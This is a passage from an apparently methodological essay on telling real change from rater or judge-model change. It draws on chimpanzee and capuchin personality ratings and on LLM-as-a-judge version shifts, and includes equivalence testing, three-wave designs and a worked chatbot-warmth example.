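The check also helps with the Texas chimpanzees. Higher ratings on every adjective would have lowered dominance, because five of its eight adjectives count negatively. Lower ratings on every adjective would have lowered openness, because all six of its adjectives count positively, but average openness hardly changed. So a general tendency to rate high or low can't explain the whole pattern, though the new raters could still have judged boldness differently.

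Tests of invariance can miss a change in how raters judge the animals. If new raters see all the animals as bolder, ratings on every dominance adjective shift in the same direction as they would if dominance had really risen. The adjectives still relate to one another as before, so the test does not detect the change in raters.

### Having the new judge score the old material

The most direct way to detect the effect of a change of rater is to have both raters score the same material. If a new judge gives old transcripts higher scores than the old judge did, the model that wrote them can't have caused the difference.

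*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitoring system built on this principle. The system keeps a fixed set of texts that people have already scored, and the current judge model rescores some of them at regular intervals. Because these texts stay the same, a shift in their scores must come from the judge, whereas a shift in the scores of new texts could also come from a change in the product. When Li replaced the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 test runs. When Li gave the judge stricter scoring instructions, the system was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

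If both sets of scores move at about the same time, the system always attributes the change to the judge, because the scores of the new texts are then unreliable. It would miss a product that changed in the same week until someone scored the product's old and new texts with the same judge.

Subtracting the judge's shift fully corrects the ratings only if the shift is the same for every text. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judge models score the same 348 research proposals, and found that the scores changed in a different way for each model.

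| Judge | What changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the average |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Weak proposals scored lower and strong ones higher | Score all the old material again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Even for Qwen, a correction fitted to all the scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores shifted. It could correct a group's average but not a single proposal's score. The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading them might not have noticed that its scores had become useless.

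A judge doesn't always agree with itself, so Zhang and Yang compared the agreement between old and new versions with the agreement between two passes by the same version. For Qwen and Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.68 to 0.82 between two passes by the same version, but 0.61 and 0.51 between versions. The new versions had therefore changed the order of the proposals by more than chance.

The old material also has to resemble the new. The new Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a small set chosen to include clearly good and bad proposals, but by only 0.11 on a broader set, where the difference could be due to chance. The Mistral judge that failed on proposals still distinguished good from bad in code reviews. These studies scored quality, not personality, so a developer who wants to track warmth would need old conversations with both warm and cold replies.

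### How small a change counts as none

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would not matter, such as 0.2 points in either direction, and concludes that there was no meaningful change only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those bounds. (This is the same as testing at the 5% level that the difference is above the lower bound and below the upper one.)

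The Texas chimpanzees' average extraversion fell by 0.08 points in ten years, with a 90% interval of about −0.18 to +0.02 calculated from the published averages and correlations. Whether this counts as stability depends on the bounds set for a meaningful change. The interval fits within bounds of ±0.2 but not ±0.1, so someone who chose the bounds after seeing it could reach either conclusion.

Zhang and Yang draw the same distinction about their own results. Because they calculated the bounds from the data, they treat the bounds only as ruling out effects above a certain size and do not claim to have shown that two judges are equivalent.

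The right bounds depend on how the score will be used. For a companion chatbot, they might be the smallest change in warmth that users notice. For chimpanzees, they might be the smallest difference in openness that affects who takes part in a test. Lin suggests a related rule of collecting runs until the 95% interval for the average is within, say, ±0.2 on a five-point scale, but this covers only the variation between runs.

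Researchers should also decide in advance when to test for a change. Li tested the common practice of checking for a shift after every new result at the 5% level and found that it raised a false alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Testing an unchanged model once a month for a year, with independent tests at the same level, would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time.

### Why three waves tell more than two

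Two waves of ratings can show that the rank order has changed, but not whether it will keep moving away from the original order. Suppose the correlation between two waves is 0.8 after correction for measurement error. The trait may be drifting, with each animal's position changing a little in every interval and the changes accumulating. Or each animal may have a fixed level, with temporary effects such as an illness or a new groupmate raising or lowering its score at each wave.

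A third wave of ratings can distinguish these possibilities. If the trait drifts and the second and third waves also correlate at 0.8, the first and third should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the trait is fixed and the temporary effects are unrelated between waves, 80% of the variation at any wave is lasting, so the first and third should correlate at 0.8. With a fourth wave, the first and fourth should correlate at 0.51 if the trait drifts in the same way and at 0.8 if it is fixed.

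An intermediate value, such as 0.72, would suggest that part of the trait is fixed and part drifts. A value below 0.64 could mean that animals that rose on the trait in the first interval tended to keep rising in the second.

Correcting for measurement error matters because random error behaves like a temporary effect. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.75 at every wave, a drifting trait could give observed correlations of 0.60 between neighbouring waves and 0.48 between the first and third. A researcher who skipped the correction would expect drift to give only 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 there, and would wrongly conclude from the higher observed value that part of the trait was fixed.

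The 21 capuchins rated at three ages are the closest example in the animal studies. A fixed trait with temporary effects should give similar correlations between all three pairs of ages, but theirs were 0.63 and 0.56 between neighbouring ages and 0.41 between the first and last. Drift without measurement error would give 0.35 rather than 0.41, so the result fits drift plus measurement error, or a mixture of drift and a fixed part.

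A small sample of animals can't show whether the trait changed or the measurement did. Even with 50 animals and no measurement error, a true correlation of 0.64 would usually produce an observed value anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.78. The raters also have to be comparable throughout. If the same people rate the first two waves and new people rate the third, the correlation between the first and third waves will drop, and the drop will look like drift in the trait.

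The equivalent test for a single language-model product uses its average score. If that score jumps between January and February, a third test in March can show whether it returned to the old level, as it should after a temporary fault, or stayed at the new one, as it would after an unannounced replacement of the model. Testing a separate model on the same dates would show whether the testing software had changed.

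### A worked example with two versions

Suppose a developer replaces version A of a chatbot with version B and uses a judge model to score transcripts from each for warmth, from 1 to 5. Version A scores 3.8 and version B scores 4.1, but the developer also changed the judge between the two tests.

The developer ran each version 50 times with the same prompt, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. The standard error of the difference is:

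0.15 × √(2 ÷ 50) = 0.03

The gap of 0.3 is ten times larger, so it looks almost certain that version B is warmer.

The developer then draws ten wordings of the prompt for each version separately and runs each wording five times. The average scores for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error is now:

0.25 × √(2 ÷ 10) = 0.11

The gap is still 2.7 times its standard error, but the evidence for it is much weaker than before. Running the same prompts more times would hardly reduce the standard error. To get it back to 0.03 by adding wordings, the developer would need about 140 for each version.

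Finally, the new judge scores version A's old transcripts and gives them 4.0 on average, 0.2 higher than the old judge did. When the new judge scores both versions, the gap is 4.1 − 4.0, or 0.1, less than one standard error.

| What the comparison takes into account | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Different wordings | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Different wordings and the new judge | 0.1 | 0.11 |

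This doesn't show that the versions are equally warm. If the developer had decided beforehand that differences of up to 0.2 don't matter, the whole 90% interval would have to lie between −0.2 and 0.2 to show that they are. It runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the result is inconclusive.

Using the same ten wordings for both versions would give a more precise comparison, because a wording that makes both versions warmer no longer affects the gap. Suppose the gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error then drops to about 0.03, and a gap of 0.1 has a 90% interval from about 0.04 to 0.16. Version B would be slightly warmer than version A, by an amount the developer had decided was too small to matter.

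Using the same judge to rate both versions of a language model removes differences in leniency between judges, but that judge might still prefer one version's style. A second judge from another company, or people who don't know which version wrote which transcript, could test for that.

### What researchers can go back and repeat

If no one filmed a chimpanzee when it was rated in 2006, new keepers can't score how it behaved then, and no one can rate that behavior on a question missing from the old form. The best substitute is to have some of the original raters score the animals again alongside the new ones. If the two groups now give the same animals different scores, the difference comes from the raters, though the original raters may also have become stricter over the years.

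With film, new raters could score old and new recordings in a random order without knowing the dates. But a few hours of film can't replace months of daily contact, and raters could often guess an animal's age. Agreement between raters also doesn't prove that they are right. Uher and Asendorpf describe the objection that raters may agree because they share ideas about which traits go together. *Observations versus assessments of personality* compared 49 people's ratings of 150 capuchins with 146 measures of the monkeys' behaviour and found substantial biases in the ratings. Researchers could also use film to count behaviour in the same way at both dates.

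Animal researchers can also compare individuals within a colony. *A Human Model for Primate Personality* (Weiss, 2017) cites a study of female rhesus monkeys in which confidence and sociability became much less stable in females that gave birth for the first time between assessments, while excitability did not. New raters would probably change the scores of other females too, so a change limited to new mothers and to two traits is better evidence that the animals themselves changed.

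A researcher can rerun an old version of a language model, with new questions and a new judge, for as long as that version remains available. Anyone with a copy of an open model's files can do this indefinitely, but a company decides when to withdraw a model that runs only on its servers. Lin recommends using the programming interface instead of the chat website, since websites often don't let users choose an exact version and may add notes from earlier conversations.

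Even a named version may change without notice, so it is safer to alternate between runs of the old and new versions within the same week. Alternating would also have let Shao and colleagues separate the effect of their reworded instructions from the effect of any change on the providers' servers.

Once a model version is gone, researchers can test only its saved text. A new judge can score old transcripts for any trait that shows in them, even one nobody thought to measure at the time. But the transcripts don't show how the old model would have answered other prompts, so a developer who expects to compare versions later should save answers to a wide range of prompts before withdrawing the old one.
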